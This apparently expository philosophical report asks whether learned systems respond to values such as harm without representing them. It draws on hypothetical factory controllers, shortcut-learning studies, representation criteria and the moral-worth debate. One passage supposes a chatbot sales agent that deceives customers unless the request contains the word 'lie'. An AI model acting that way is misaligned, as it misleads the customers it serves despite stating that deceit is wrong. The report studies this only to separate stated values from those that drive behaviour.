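# Testing whether learned systems respond to values they do not explicitly represent

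## What does it mean to respond to a value without representing it?

A learned system is a machine or program whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from rules written by a programmer. Chatbots are learned systems, as are many programs that control robots. Their behaviour often varies with things that matter to people. For example, a chatbot declines to help with a fraud, or a robot arm halts when somebody reaches into its path. This behaviour alone doesn't establish that the system has picked up on what is bad about fraud or a crushed hand, though it may have. Training adjusts a system until its outputs are right on the training examples, and there is usually more than one way to get them right. The system might have an internal state that stands for harm and steers its output. It might instead react to particular injuries without representing harm as such. Or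 it might react to something that happened to be present whenever people got hurt.

In *Morality first?*, Sharadin (2024) argues that useful AI systems should be able to "represent and respond to" human values. He treats values as features of the environment, much like the weights and shapes of objects. A warehouse robot has to handle a thousand-kilogram crate differently from a one-kilogram box, and on his view an AI system likewise has to tell harmful behaviour from harmless. This comparison leaves open whether representing and responding always go together. An explicit representation is, roughly, an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses as information about that thing, and that can be wrong. A seesaw responds to weight by tipping towards the heavier child, but few people would say that anything in the plank represents weight. Could a learned system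 likewise respond to harm without representing it?

### Values, constituting features and cues

"Value" here means what is good or bad about a situation or an act, such as the badness of a harm. A natural feature is a property that one can describe without evaluative words: a broken wrist, a false statement, the colour of a coat. When someone shuts a finger in a car door, what is bad about it is the crushed finger and the pain. Those are the constituting features, the natural features in which the value consists in that case. Different features can constitute the same value. A person locked in a cold store has also come to harm, with no crushed finger anywhere. (Most philosophers think that a value cannot change unless some natural feature changes too, which makes values awkward to test for.)

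A cue is a feature that accompanies a value in the training data but is not part of it. An ambulance siren usually means that somebody is hurt, but the siren is not part of what makes the accident bad. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, the philosopher Joshua May says that deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. If every lie in a set of training examples happened to be dated a Monday, the date would be a cue, and a system could learn to flag Mondays.

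Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early twentieth century, is a famous example of reliance on a cue. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse reached the right answers without doing arithmetic, by reacting to small movements his trainer made unknowingly.

The value of a situation is different from a system's preferences. An injury is bad for the worker whatever a machine tends to do about it. Much research on AI and values concerns preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, for instance, put self-driving-car dilemmas to many language models and measured nine preferences, such as sparing humans over pets or larger groups over smaller ones. Those measurements indicate whom a model would save, which is a separate matter from whether it responds to harm when harm is present. A saboteur could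 build a controller that speeds a machine up every time a worker gets hurt. Its preferences would be terrible, but it would respond to harm very precisely. Another controller might be so cautious that it stops the machine at every flicker of the camera, whether or not anyone is being harmed.

### Covariation, counterfactuals and interventions

Two things covary when they change together, whatever the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the standard example of a barometer. Atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, but the needle and the storm don't affect each other. Someone who had only records of the two could not tell whether barometers cause storms.

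Saying more than that requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Suzy throws a rock at a window while Billy ties his shoes, and the window shatters. The window would have stayed whole if Suzy hadn't thrown the rock, but it would still have shattered if Billy hadn't tied his shoes. Similarly, a system tracks a value when its response would have been different if the value had been different, and the same if the value had been the same.

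Philosophers have found it very hard to say in general which facts a counterfactual may take for granted. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match is dry and that the room contains oxygen. The same problem arises when we ask whether a system tracks a value. Suppose that everyone who gets hurt in a certain factory is wearing an orange vest, and that nobody else wears one. If an injured worker would not have been wearing the vest had they not been hurt, then a machine that reacts only to vests would have behaved differently without the harm, and it seems to track harm. If the worker would still have been wearing the vest, the machine would have behaved the same way, and it no longer seems to track harm.

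An intervention settles what to hold fixed, because it sets one variable from outside and leaves the system's other mechanisms as they were. For example, turning a barometer's needle by hand does not bring a storm. The needle's setting must not depend on the air pressure, since an experimenter who checks the pressure first and sets the needle to match will find that needle and storm still agree. A drug trial can go wrong in another way, because patients may recover simply because a doctor gave them a pill, whatever was in it. The encyclopedia's term for the right kind of change is "surgical", meaning that any effect must come through the variable the experimenter set.

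Responding to a value means producing an output because of the features that constitute the value, not because of cues. Whether it requires anything more is disputed.

### Four controllers for one machine

Suppose a controller watches a factory machine through a camera and has two outputs, stopping the machine and calling for help. To set aside arguments about what harm really is, we stipulate that harm in this factory consists only in a worker being injured or trapped. Injury and entrapment are then the constituting features of harm. In training, injury, entrapment and an orange vest on the worker always occurred together or not at all. The vest is a cue, since it accompanied harm in training but is not part of it. The correct behaviour in training is to use both outputs when there is harm and neither when there is none.

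Here are four controllers that could come out of such training. Assume that their detectors never make mistakes.

| Controller | What happens inside | When it stops the machine and calls for help |
|---|---|---|
| A | One detector, for the vest, drives both outputs | Vest |
| B | One detector, for injury, drives both outputs | Injury |
| C | Separate detectors for injury and entrapment, each with its own wire to each output | Injury or entrapment |
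| D | The same two detectors feed a single harm state, and that state drives both outputs | Injury or entrapment |

All four score perfectly in training, but that only weakly constrains which rule each one follows. Three features, each present or absent, give eight possible combinations, and the training data contain only two of them, which are all three features present and all three absent. A rule for stopping the machine must specify whether to stop it in each of the eight cases. The training data fix two of those answers and leave six free, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules fit the data perfectly. A follows one of these rules, B follows another, and C and D share a third.

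New examples of the familiar kind don't help either, since they show the same two combinations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) named this problem, calling a training process underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on examples held back from training. The paper found that such predictors behaved very differently after deployment, in fields from medical imaging to language processing.

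Machine-learning researchers call reliance on a cue shortcut learning, but they define it differently, and the difference matters for the factory. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that, during training, the cue carry information about the right answer that the proper feature lacks. The vest fails this condition because it adds nothing once the controller has detected an injury. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) has a looser condition, which the vest meets: shortcuts arise when relevant factors *u* and irrelevant factors *v* are not independent in the training data, so that *p*(*u*, *v*) ≠ *p*(*u*)*p*(*v*). In the factory, accuracy therefore favors neither the vest nor the injury, so something else must determine which one the learner uses, perhaps that bright orange is easy to detect.

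### Which controllers look alike, and why it matters

All four controllers behave the same while the factory stays as it was in training. A behaves differently from the other three once vests and harm no longer go together. B differs from C and D only when a worker is trapped but not injured, so anyone who never sees that case will mistake B for a controller that covers all harm. C and D give the same outputs on all eight combinations.

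A factory manager who wants to rely on the controller next year, with new uniforms and a new machine, has good reason to avoid A and B. Robot researchers have encountered A's problem in practice. *When Listening Becomes Easier*, a 2026 paper, describes robot controllers whose training paired each instruction with its own irrelevant visual cue. A controller that follows the cue does as well on those pairs as one that follows the instruction. They behave differently only when someone gives one task's instruction with another task's cue.

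Something similar happens to AI agents that use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 500 factual questions, which call for web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for running code. In one version, they put a tag resembling a web-index label in front of every factual question. When they then gave the trained agent school mathematics problems, it searched the web on 0.9% of them without the tag and 40.1% with it. Accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the tag, 83.0% with it), so a person who checked only the answers would probably not have noticed the extra searches.

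The same experiments show that a cue in the data doesn't guarantee a shortcut. Programming-style tags on the mathematics problems produced little or no misplaced use of code, and Yang and colleagues connect this with the agent's barely improving at mathematics during training. When they moved those tags to the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, needless searching rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. So training like the factory's could produce A, but nobody can infer A from the training data alone.

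Cars provide a case closer to the orange vest. The American Automobile Association drove cars at a pedestrian dummy at 40 km/h for AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). By day, the Honda Accord, Toyota Camry and Chevrolet Malibu avoided the dummy in five runs out of five, whether it wore ordinary clothes or high-visibility gear. A daytime tester would have called the three equivalent. At night their results were far apart:

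| Runs without impact at night | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, had already reported that clothing affected pedestrian crash prevention. At a dimly lit crossing, a Honda CR-V approaching at 25 mph cut its speed by an average of 9% for a dummy in black, 95% for one in white, and not at all for one in black with reflective strips. Being hit would harm a person just as much in any of these outfits. These results don't prove that the car was responding to a learned cue, since IIHS could not say why the strips caused trouble, and reflections may have confused the sensors. The road tests do show that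 scores can be equal in one setting and differ widely in another.

The worry is subtler with language models because they are so good at saying the right thing. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that when leading models write marking schemes for the analysis of moral cases, they capture 83–89% of the considerations in schemes written by people and add many of their own. This is strong evidence that models can identify what matters in a case, but it doesn't show whether those considerations also drive what they do. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) separate moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In the factory, A has performance without competence, so it performs perfectly only until the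 uniforms change. Haas and colleagues care about the difference because competence is likely to be the best evidence that good performance will continue at scale.

C and D respond identically to injury, entrapment and vests, but the difference between them could matter when something else changes. Suppose the owners decide that breathing solvent fumes also counts as harm, and fit a detector for it. In D, engineers only have to connect the detector to the harm state for fumes to trigger both outputs. In C, they have to connect it to each output separately, and if they forget the connection that calls for help, the machine stops without calling anyone.

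C seems to meet the definition of responding to harm, because its outputs depend on exactly the features that constitute harm, without relying on any cue. But nothing in C brings injury and entrapment together. One could describe it completely as a device that responds to injury and also to entrapment, and the word "harm" would then come only from the people who wrote the stipulation. D at least has a state that might represent harm, although an engineer's label doesn't make that state a representation.

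The other question is how to establish which controller a system has. We know the wiring in the factory example because we stipulated it. We have no wiring diagram for a language model, and even a short prompt combines several properties. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which has moral content, calls for a normative judgment and contains the word "morally". A part of the model that affects the answer could be responding to any of these.

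## When does a system represent a value?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This description helped predict the rival's play, since opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board, but no part of the program represented anything like "get the queen out early". Similarly, saying that a controller stops its machine because people are getting hurt can predict what the controller does, even though there may be nothing inside it that represents harm.

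### Information without representation

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a chess program could come to behave like this. One is through the order in which it considers its pieces. Suppose it considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other move scores well. If the scoring rewards aggression, few opening moves by the other pieces will score well, so the program will turn to the queen early in game after game.

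The tendency can also depend on the opponents. A program might fight for the centre of the board so clumsily that good players threaten its knights, which only the queen can protect. Cummins compares this to directions to his house made up of turns and landmarks. The directions lead to the right door only because of how the streets are laid out. If the landmarks are parked cars, the directions work only while the neighbours park where they usually do. Similarly, the vest detector in the factory's Controller A leads it to injured workers only as long as they wear vests.

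Or the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, bring out the queen". Even then, Cummins argues, the program would carry out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores them, updates them and consults them when it picks a move. Controller C likewise carries out the rule "stop for injury or entrapment" without representing it, although its detectors may well represent injury and entrapment.

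Dennett required less of a system's internals. As *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) summarises his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them picks out real patterns in its behaviour. C and D behave identically, so this view gives us little reason to say that D represents harm and C doesn't. It also makes it hard to see how any system could respond reliably to harm without representing it. This report's question therefore needs a stricter sense of representation, such as the one in *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025), where a representation is something inside a system that stands for something else, often outside it.

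Even in the stricter sense, information can be more or less explicit. A camera image of an injured worker may contain everything needed to detect harm, but extracting that from the pixels takes a lot of computation. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed that information is more explicit, for a given system, the less computation the system needs to extract it. The numeral "5" gives the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, except perhaps to someone who has memorised the powers of five. By this measure, harm is only slightly less explicit in C than in D, since one more step would combine C's two readings into an answer. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) keeps a requirement on how the system structures the information, but also treats explicitness as a matter of degree. So there may be no sharp line between a system that represents harm explicitly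 and one that only has the information needed to work it out.

### Why covariation is too little

D's harm state is on when somebody is hurt and off when nobody is. Representations can be false, as when a map shows a bridge that collapsed years ago, and such errors are hard to explain if this kind of match is all it takes to represent something. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who applied information theory to the mind in 1981, used "information" in a sense that rules out error, because a state carries the information that someone is hurt only if someone is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if a state had to carry such information whenever it represented something, it could never misrepresent anything.

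A weaker notion of information allows for mistakes. Smoke makes fire more likely, even though smoke sometimes occurs without fire. But Shea points out that in this sense every state carries information about many things. D's harm state makes an injury more likely, and also a pool of blood, an insurance claim and a pattern of light on the camera sensor. We can't find what a state represents by picking its strongest correlation, because that is usually with one of the system's own neighbouring states. A weak correlation may be the important one, as when an animal flees at a sound that only slightly raises the chance of a predator.

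If the detectors can make mistakes, red paint on a worker's overalls might also set off the injury detector. We want to count this as an error, but the detector's state covaries better with "injury or red paint" than with injury alone. If the state means "injury or red paint", the detector was right. If its meaning includes everything that could set it off, the detector can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

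Dretske argued that a state gets its meaning while the system is learning. If the state comes to correlate with injury during that period, it means injury, and a later response to paint is an error. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, objected that paint would also have triggered the state during learning if any had been present, so the system had been learning to detect "injury or paint" all along. This objection is a serious difficulty for learned systems because their training data leave many cases open.

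Under Fodor's own proposal, the detector represents injury because its response to paint depends on its response to injuries, and not the reverse. Paint sets off the detector only because it looks like blood and injuries set the detector off. If injuries no longer did, neither would paint, but a detector that learned to ignore paint could still respond to injuries.

Shea looks instead at what a state does for the system. The philosopher Egan summarises Shea's conditions as follows. The system must have a task function, which is roughly an outcome that it brings about robustly and that some process, such as learning from feedback, has stabilised. The state must have a relation to the environment, such as a correlation, that the system can exploit for this task. The way the system processes the state must also be crucial to performing the task. If these conditions hold and the state's correlation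 with something explains the system's success, the state represents that thing. In training, stopping the machine succeeded because somebody was hurt, not because of paint, so responding to paint is an error on this account too.

The two proposals seem to disagree about A. Harm sets off A's detector only because hurt workers wear vests, so by Fodor's test the detector represents vests and makes no mistake when an unhurt worker wears one. On Shea's account, the detector would represent harm, because stopping for vests succeeded in training due to the link between vests and harm, and it would be wrong about the unhurt worker. If Shea's account is right, A represents harm without responding to it, since its outputs depend only on vests. Representing a value would then not simply be a more demanding version of responding to it.

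History also matters in Shea's account. If someone happened to assemble an exact copy of D from spare parts, the copy would at first represent nothing, because no learning had given it a task. Nobody could discover this by testing the copy, only by finding out where it came from.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas like these into criteria that researchers can test on language models. The criteria apply to a pattern of activations, meaning the hidden states that a model produces across the inputs of some task. To count as representing a property, the pattern should carry information about the property, the model should use that information to perform the task, and the pattern should be capable of misrepresenting the property. Harding offers these criteria as parts that different theories can use,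 and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient conditions.

**Information.** The activations bear information about a property if a probe, a small classifier trained to read the property off them, does well on new inputs. The underlying quantity is the mutual information

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property *Z*, in bits, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations *h*. We can work this out for the factory. Suppose first that half the training examples show harm, and then that all eight combinations occur equally often:

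| Internal state | Bits about harm, training data | Bits about harm, all eight combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A's vest detector | 1 | 0 |
| B's injury detector | 1 | 0.31 |
| C's two detectors together | 1 | 0.81 |
| D's harm state | 1 | 0.81 |

In the training data, even the vest detector carries all the information about harm. Across the eight combinations, it carries none, while C and D still carry all of it (0.81 bits, because harm is now present in six of the eight cases). C and D therefore both meet this criterion.

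**Use.** To test whether a system uses information about a property, an experimenter changes the activations so that suitable probes can recover less of that information, leaves other information intact, and checks whether the output gets worse. Leaving the other information intact is hard. In one of Harding's examples, a language model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". Scrambling the information about which nouns are plural makes the model choose at random. But if the change also disrupted the model's analysis of the sentence's structure, the experiment wouldn't show that the model had been using grammatical number.

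In D, an experimenter can scramble the harm state while the two detectors behind it keep working, and both outputs then go wrong. This removes little other information, because the harm state alone doesn't reveal whether a worker is injured or trapped. In C, the experimenter can scramble only the detectors. Injury and entrapment together determine harm, so the experimenter can't remove the information about harm without removing some about injury or entrapment. Scrambling the detectors makes C's outputs worse too, but this gives us no reason to say that C was using harm and not just those two features.

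C's stop signal is on exactly when there is harm, but it is better understood as a command to the machine than as a representation of harm, because nothing in C uses it as information about the workers. If being on exactly when there is harm were enough to represent harm, every system that responded to harm would represent it by definition.

**Misrepresentation.** Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it. A state that carries no information about harm can't misrepresent harm. To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter takes an input on which the system fails, moves the state closer to the truth, and checks whether the output improves. When red paint activates D's harm state, switching that state off by hand lets the machine keep running, as it should. When the paint sets off C's injury detector, correcting the detector helps just as much. The detector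 misrepresents injury, but it is less clear that C misrepresents harm. If the wire from the detector to the emergency call is broken, the paint stops the machine without triggering a call, and C has no single indication of harm that could be right or wrong.

D therefore meets all three criteria for harm. C meets them for injury and for entrapment, but for harm it clearly meets only the first.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes parts of this approach. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so a state could represent harm for stopping the machine but not for calling for help. The paper objects that such narrow attributions explain less. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because it holds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Dropping it may be reasonable for a checklist of signs, but a theory of what the state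 means still has to explain how the state could be wrong. Otherwise we can't tell whether the state means "harm" or "harm or red paint".

C's two detectors could represent harm jointly only if the rest of the system used them together as a sign of harm, and in C each output takes its readings separately. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that one network may contain several vehicles of representation (the physical things that do the representing) in several formats, which is a good reason not to demand a single "harm neuron". D's harm state could be spread over thousands of units, as long as the rest of the system used those units together as a sign of harm.

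### Four grades

It helps to give names to the different things a system might have:

| Grade | What the system has inside | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Cues only | States that register features accompanying the value | A |
| Separate features | States for constituting features, with nothing to unite them | B (injury only) and C |
| Single state | One state that covers the value's whole range | D |
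| Evaluative concept | A state for the value that the system can reason with | None of the four |

The single-state grade is easy to define for the factory because we stipulated what counts as harm there. Outside the factory, nobody has a complete list of the ways people can be harmed. An experimenter who finds a state that covers beatings, burns and fraud still doesn't know whether it also covers humiliation.

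A system with an evaluative concept can reason with it as well as use it to trigger outputs. Cummins holds that something counts as knowledge or belief only if the system can at least use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. According to Burr and Keeling's *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, people's actual moral reasoning involves concepts such as fairness, duty and blame. A fifth controller, E, might have such a concept of harm. If somebody tells E that solvent fumes damage the lungs, it begins stopping the machine for fumes without any new wiring. When a sudden stop would drop a heavy load on a second worker, E compares the two harms before it acts. D can do neither, because its harm state only triggers the same two outputs every time.

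A system may also put a value into words without using it internally. A chatbot could explain well why deceiving a customer is wrong and then, when acting as a sales agent, refuse to deceive only if the request contains the word "lie". As Cummins says of rules in general, knowing a rule isn't enough to be able to execute it. Conversely, D has a harm state but no words, and most people follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. A system's description of its own values is therefore weak evidence about which grade it belongs to.

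### Moral perception without moral content

People may sometimes be in a position like C's. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, argue that human attention tends to be sensitive to "moral difference-makers", the features that matter morally in a situation, and that this doesn't require perception to represent moral properties such as wrongness. In an example they take from the philosopher Laurence Blum, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while a woman stands nearby with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of the woman, but only Joan notices her discomfort. It is enough for the discomfort to catch Joan's attention and affect what she does, without her seeing badness as she might see a colour.

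There is good evidence that attention can affect such decisions. In an experiment that Vance and Werner cite, people accepted or rejected ways of dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. Under time pressure, their generosity depended strongly on whose payoff they looked at first. In some trials the experimenters randomly chose which payoff people saw first, and the order still affected generosity, so the result wasn't only due to generous people choosing to look at the partner's payoff first.

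The evidence that attention is sensitive to morality in particular is weaker. Vance and Werner also rely on a study in which experimenters flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, and participants identified moral words such as "justice" and "victim" more often than other words. González Arias (2023), in *Moral Perception*, points out that other researchers got the same effect with words about fashion and transport, so the effect may come from related words priming one another, whatever their subject.

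Faces raise the vest problem again. In several of the studies people attended to faces, but a grimace is only a sign of pain, not what makes pain bad. Vance and Werner reply that expressions go with emotions across a wide range of counterfactual situations, and that people look at faces to monitor how others feel. A grimace is therefore a far better guide than an orange vest, though it is still a cue.

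Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, objects that the explanations in these studies rely mostly on thought, and asks what directs attention to begin with. On her account, a morally sensitive person has information organised around moral categories, so some of it comes to mind more easily. If so, Joan notices the discomfort partly because of moral categories she already has, even if her eyesight represents nothing moral. *What attentional moral perception cannot do but emotions can* argues that attention of this kind can't put anyone in a position to know moral truths unless they have some other way of becoming aware of moral properties. The people in the experiments presumably had moral concepts already. Their results therefore support the claim that perception can respond to values without representing them, but don't show that a whole system could do so without representing values anywhere.

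### Is a single harm state already a representation?

D has no moral concepts, but its harm state carries information about harm, affects both outputs, and can be wrong. One might object that this is already enough to represent the value, and that E's ability to reason is useful but not necessary.

The usual reply is that "injured or trapped" describes what D's state picks out as well as "harm" does. Shea discusses a general form of this difficulty, the qua problem. A dog is also a brown, furry, medium-sized object, and a theory of representation has to specify which of these properties a state represents. Nothing in D gives a reason to prefer the evaluative description. D can't treat harm as a reason against anything, or assess whether stopping the machine would make matters worse. If its owners found that some kinds of entrapment are harmless, D could not take that into account.

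This reply shows that D doesn't represent harm as something bad, but not that D fails to represent harm. People thought about water for thousands of years without thinking of it as H₂O, and D could similarly represent harm without representing it as harm. In this factory, harm just consists in being injured or trapped, so a state that stands for "injured or trapped" stands for harm. D therefore fails to represent the value only if representing a value requires representing it as a value. Anyone who claims that a language model responds to fairness without representing it has to show that no single state in the model stands for fairness, not just that the model reasons badly about it.

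## Is tracking a value enough to count as responding to it?

Controllers C and D track harm, since both would have left the machine running if nobody had been injured or trapped. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick used counterfactuals of this kind to describe people who do the right thing and would not have done it if it had been wrong. He defined knowledge in the same way, so that you know it is raining if it is raining, you believe it is, you would not believe it if it were dry, and you would believe it if it were raining. He thought an act could similarly track rightness, and he hoped this would preserve something valuable in our actions even if earlier causes determine all of them.

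### Nozick's conditions

Applying the definition of knowledge directly to action gives two conditions: the person would not do the act if it weren't right, and would do it if it were. *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (Berker, 2019) explains why "right" can't mean the same thing in both conditions.

Suppose it means "permitted". A donor gives to one charity when giving to another would also have been fine. She could easily have chosen the other one, so it isn't true that she would give to the first whenever that is permitted, but this is no fault in her. Now suppose it means "mandatory", and that the donor has to give to the first charity because she promised to. Without the promise she could have given to either, and she might well have picked the first anyway. So she would have done the act even if it hadn't been mandatory, which is no fault in her either. Nozick therefore used a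 different word in each condition:

- If the act weren't permitted, the person wouldn't do it.
- If the act were mandatory, the person would do it.

Nozick's conditions concern the whole act, so meeting them is different from tracking a single value. When a sudden stop would drop a load on a second worker and do more harm than it prevents, stopping is forbidden, but Controller D stops the machine anyway. It tracks harm without tracking whether it is right to stop, while Controller E could track both. The conditions are also lenient, because a controller can meet both of them without tracking harm at all. For example, a controller that stops the machine at every flicker of the camera meets them in a factory where stopping is always permitted.

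Asking what someone would have done if the act weren't permitted does not mean imagining that morality itself had been different. Nozick excludes any "grand moral change in the universe" and considers situations in which the ordinary facts differ, such as one where the charity is a fraud. (Nicholas Sturgeon used a related counterfactual to test whether moral facts explain anything.)

Whether a response tracks a value also depends on which act we ask about. In Berker's example, going to the library may track rightness, and anyone who goes to the library goes outside at some point this decade. But going outside this decade doesn't track rightness, because the person would have done that anyway. Similarly, D's stopping the machine at 10:04 tracks harm, but if the machine is idle every night, its being idle at some time this week doesn't.

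Nozick noticed a further problem. Someone might think carefully about whether an act is right and do it because they conclude that it is. But if the act hadn't been right, the question might never have come up, and they would have done it anyway, perhaps out of habit. The condition about permission then fails, even though they acted on good reasoning. The remedy is to hold the motive fixed. In Berker's reconstruction of the amended definition, which Nozick never wrote out, the person does the act from some motive M. If the act weren't permitted and they considered it on the basis of M, they wouldn't do it. If it were mandatory and they considered it on the basis of M, they would. Habit no longer matters, because both conditions concern only what the person would do on the basis of M.

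For a machine, the equivalent is to hold fixed the mechanism that produced the output. But we must first identify that mechanism, which may not be possible from outputs alone.

Nozick also suggested that an act can plausibly track an evaluative fact only through the person's knowledge of that fact. The act would depend on a belief that it is right, and the belief would track the truth. He later added a desire to do what is right. If he was correct, neither C nor D could track rightness, since neither has beliefs about right and wrong. Berker replies that this is one way of tracking rightness and that we have no reason to exclude others. This belief and desire together are only one motive that could take the place of M. C seems to support this reply. In a factory where stopping is right exactly when there is harm, C's outputs depend on rightness as the definition requires. Anyone who sides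 with Nozick has to explain why this isn't tracking at all, rather than an unimpressive form of it.

Nozick eventually decided that we might be happy to track value, but that doing so is not free will. Berker agrees, because it would be odd if only right acts were free, and suggests that Nozick had instead found an early theory of moral worth.

### Reliable by accident

The debate about moral worth is about when somebody deserves credit for doing the right thing. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that people deserve no credit for doing the right thing by accident. Although this section isn't about credit, their arguments about what counts as an accident help to show whether tracking a value is enough to count as responding to it.

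Kant described a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, imagines a world where an invisible hand makes the profit motive lead reliably to right actions. She argues that even there, the grocer acts well only by accident. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and happens to read a fine novel.

Controller A could be in the same position. Suppose the foreman puts an orange vest on every worker who gets hurt or trapped, so that the ambulance crew can find them, and lets nobody else wear one. If nobody were harmed, there would be no vest and A would not stop the machine, so A tracks harm even if we hold its mechanism fixed. But A would also stop the machine for a vest on a coat hook. Tracking therefore isn't enough, unless we are willing to say that A responds to harm for as long as the foreman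 follows his rule.

Arpaly instead holds that people deserve credit for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits 2010) defends a similar view, on which the person's reasons for acting must coincide with the reasons that morally justify the act. Neither view requires the person to think of the act as right.

Wanting to do the right thing isn't enough either. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who believes that killing is generally acceptable but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Killing Tamara is wrong, but not because she is Jewish, so Ron gets the right answer by accident. In the terms used here, he is following a cue. A system could therefore have an evaluative concept, and even care about morality, without responding to the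 value in a given case.

To apply either view, we need to know which features make an act right. Arpaly accepts that a full theory of moral worth has to wait for that answer. Markovits thinks much of the debate can go on without it, although her own account has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism. In the factory case, we stipulated which features make an act right.

### Huckleberry Finn

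The standard example supporting Arpaly's and Markovits's view comes from Mark Twain. Huckleberry Finn travels down the river with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He thinks it over, finds no flaw in this belief, and decides to turn Jim in. When the opportunity comes, he can't do it. He concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well stay a bad boy.

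On Arpaly's reading, Huck spends weeks noticing things about Jim without reflecting on them. Jim talks like Huck, knows what Huck knows and shares his superstitions. Huck comes to treat him as a person and once apologises to him, to his surprise. He then protects Jim because Jim is a person, which is also the reason it is right to protect him. Arpaly says the belief that he is acting rightly isn't "anywhere in his head", but he doesn't do the right thing by accident.

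Arpaly contrasts this with a Huck who can't bear the sight of a man in chains, perhaps because of a mechanism like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes. She argues that this squeamish Huck wouldn't be acting for reasons. This is a problem for C, because a wire from an injury detector to a stop switch looks more like squeamishness than like Huck's growing acquaintance with Jim. Part of the difference may be breadth, since Huck picks up Jim's personhood from many signs and it affects his conduct in many ways, whereas C has two detectors and two outputs. But it is hard to say how much breadth would turn a reflex into a response to a reason.

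### Three stricter requirements

In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), the philosopher Paulina Sliwa holds that a right act has moral worth only if it comes from a concern to do what is right and from knowledge that the act is right. Her example of someone with the concern but not the knowledge is a bureaucrat who cares about doing right but believes this means carrying out his superior's orders without question. If an order happens to be good, he does the right thing by luck. Huck, as Arpaly describes him, also lacks this knowledge, so on Sliwa's view he did the right thing by luck.

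Zoë Johnson King objects that Sliwa asks too much in requiring knowledge. Someone who swims out to a drowning child may have no idea whether she will reach him in time, so she can't know that she is rescuing him. Yet if she succeeds, the rescue is hardly an accident.

Singh's *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality* takes a position between Sliwa's and Arpaly's. In one of Singh's examples, Anna cares deeply about telling the truth and not at all about her friend's feelings. She tells her friend a painful truth, which is right on balance. She acts for the feature that makes it right, but she would have said the same thing however much it hurt. Similarly, D does the right thing when it stops the machine for an injured worker and no load is hanging over anyone else, but it never checked for a load.

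Concern for rightness isn't enough for Singh either. Simon helps a friend move house because it is the right thing to do, but he thinks doing right means benefiting one's friends and harming one's enemies. Singh concludes that the person has to act on moral reasons as such, which means acting on the features that make the act right, because one takes them to be morally important enough to settle the matter. Huck as Arpaly describes him gets no credit on this account. But Singh thinks Arpaly has misread Huck, and that a boy moved by Jim's personhood must tacitly take it to matter morally. Otherwise he would have a strange and unexplained fixation on personhood.

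This reading of Huck is plausible, but it makes the case much harder to use. If we may credit people with a tacit moral judgement whenever they respond well, no behaviour could show that someone responded well without one.

In *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, Cunningham (2021) also finds Arpaly's view too lenient. In Cunningham's example, Lucy has promised to take her children to school, but she has a minor work meeting at the same time. She takes them because she promised, which is the right reason. But she implicitly believes that even minor meetings outweigh promises to family, unless keeping the promise would make her happy, as it would today. Her understanding of promises is so poor that she seems to have done the right thing by accident.

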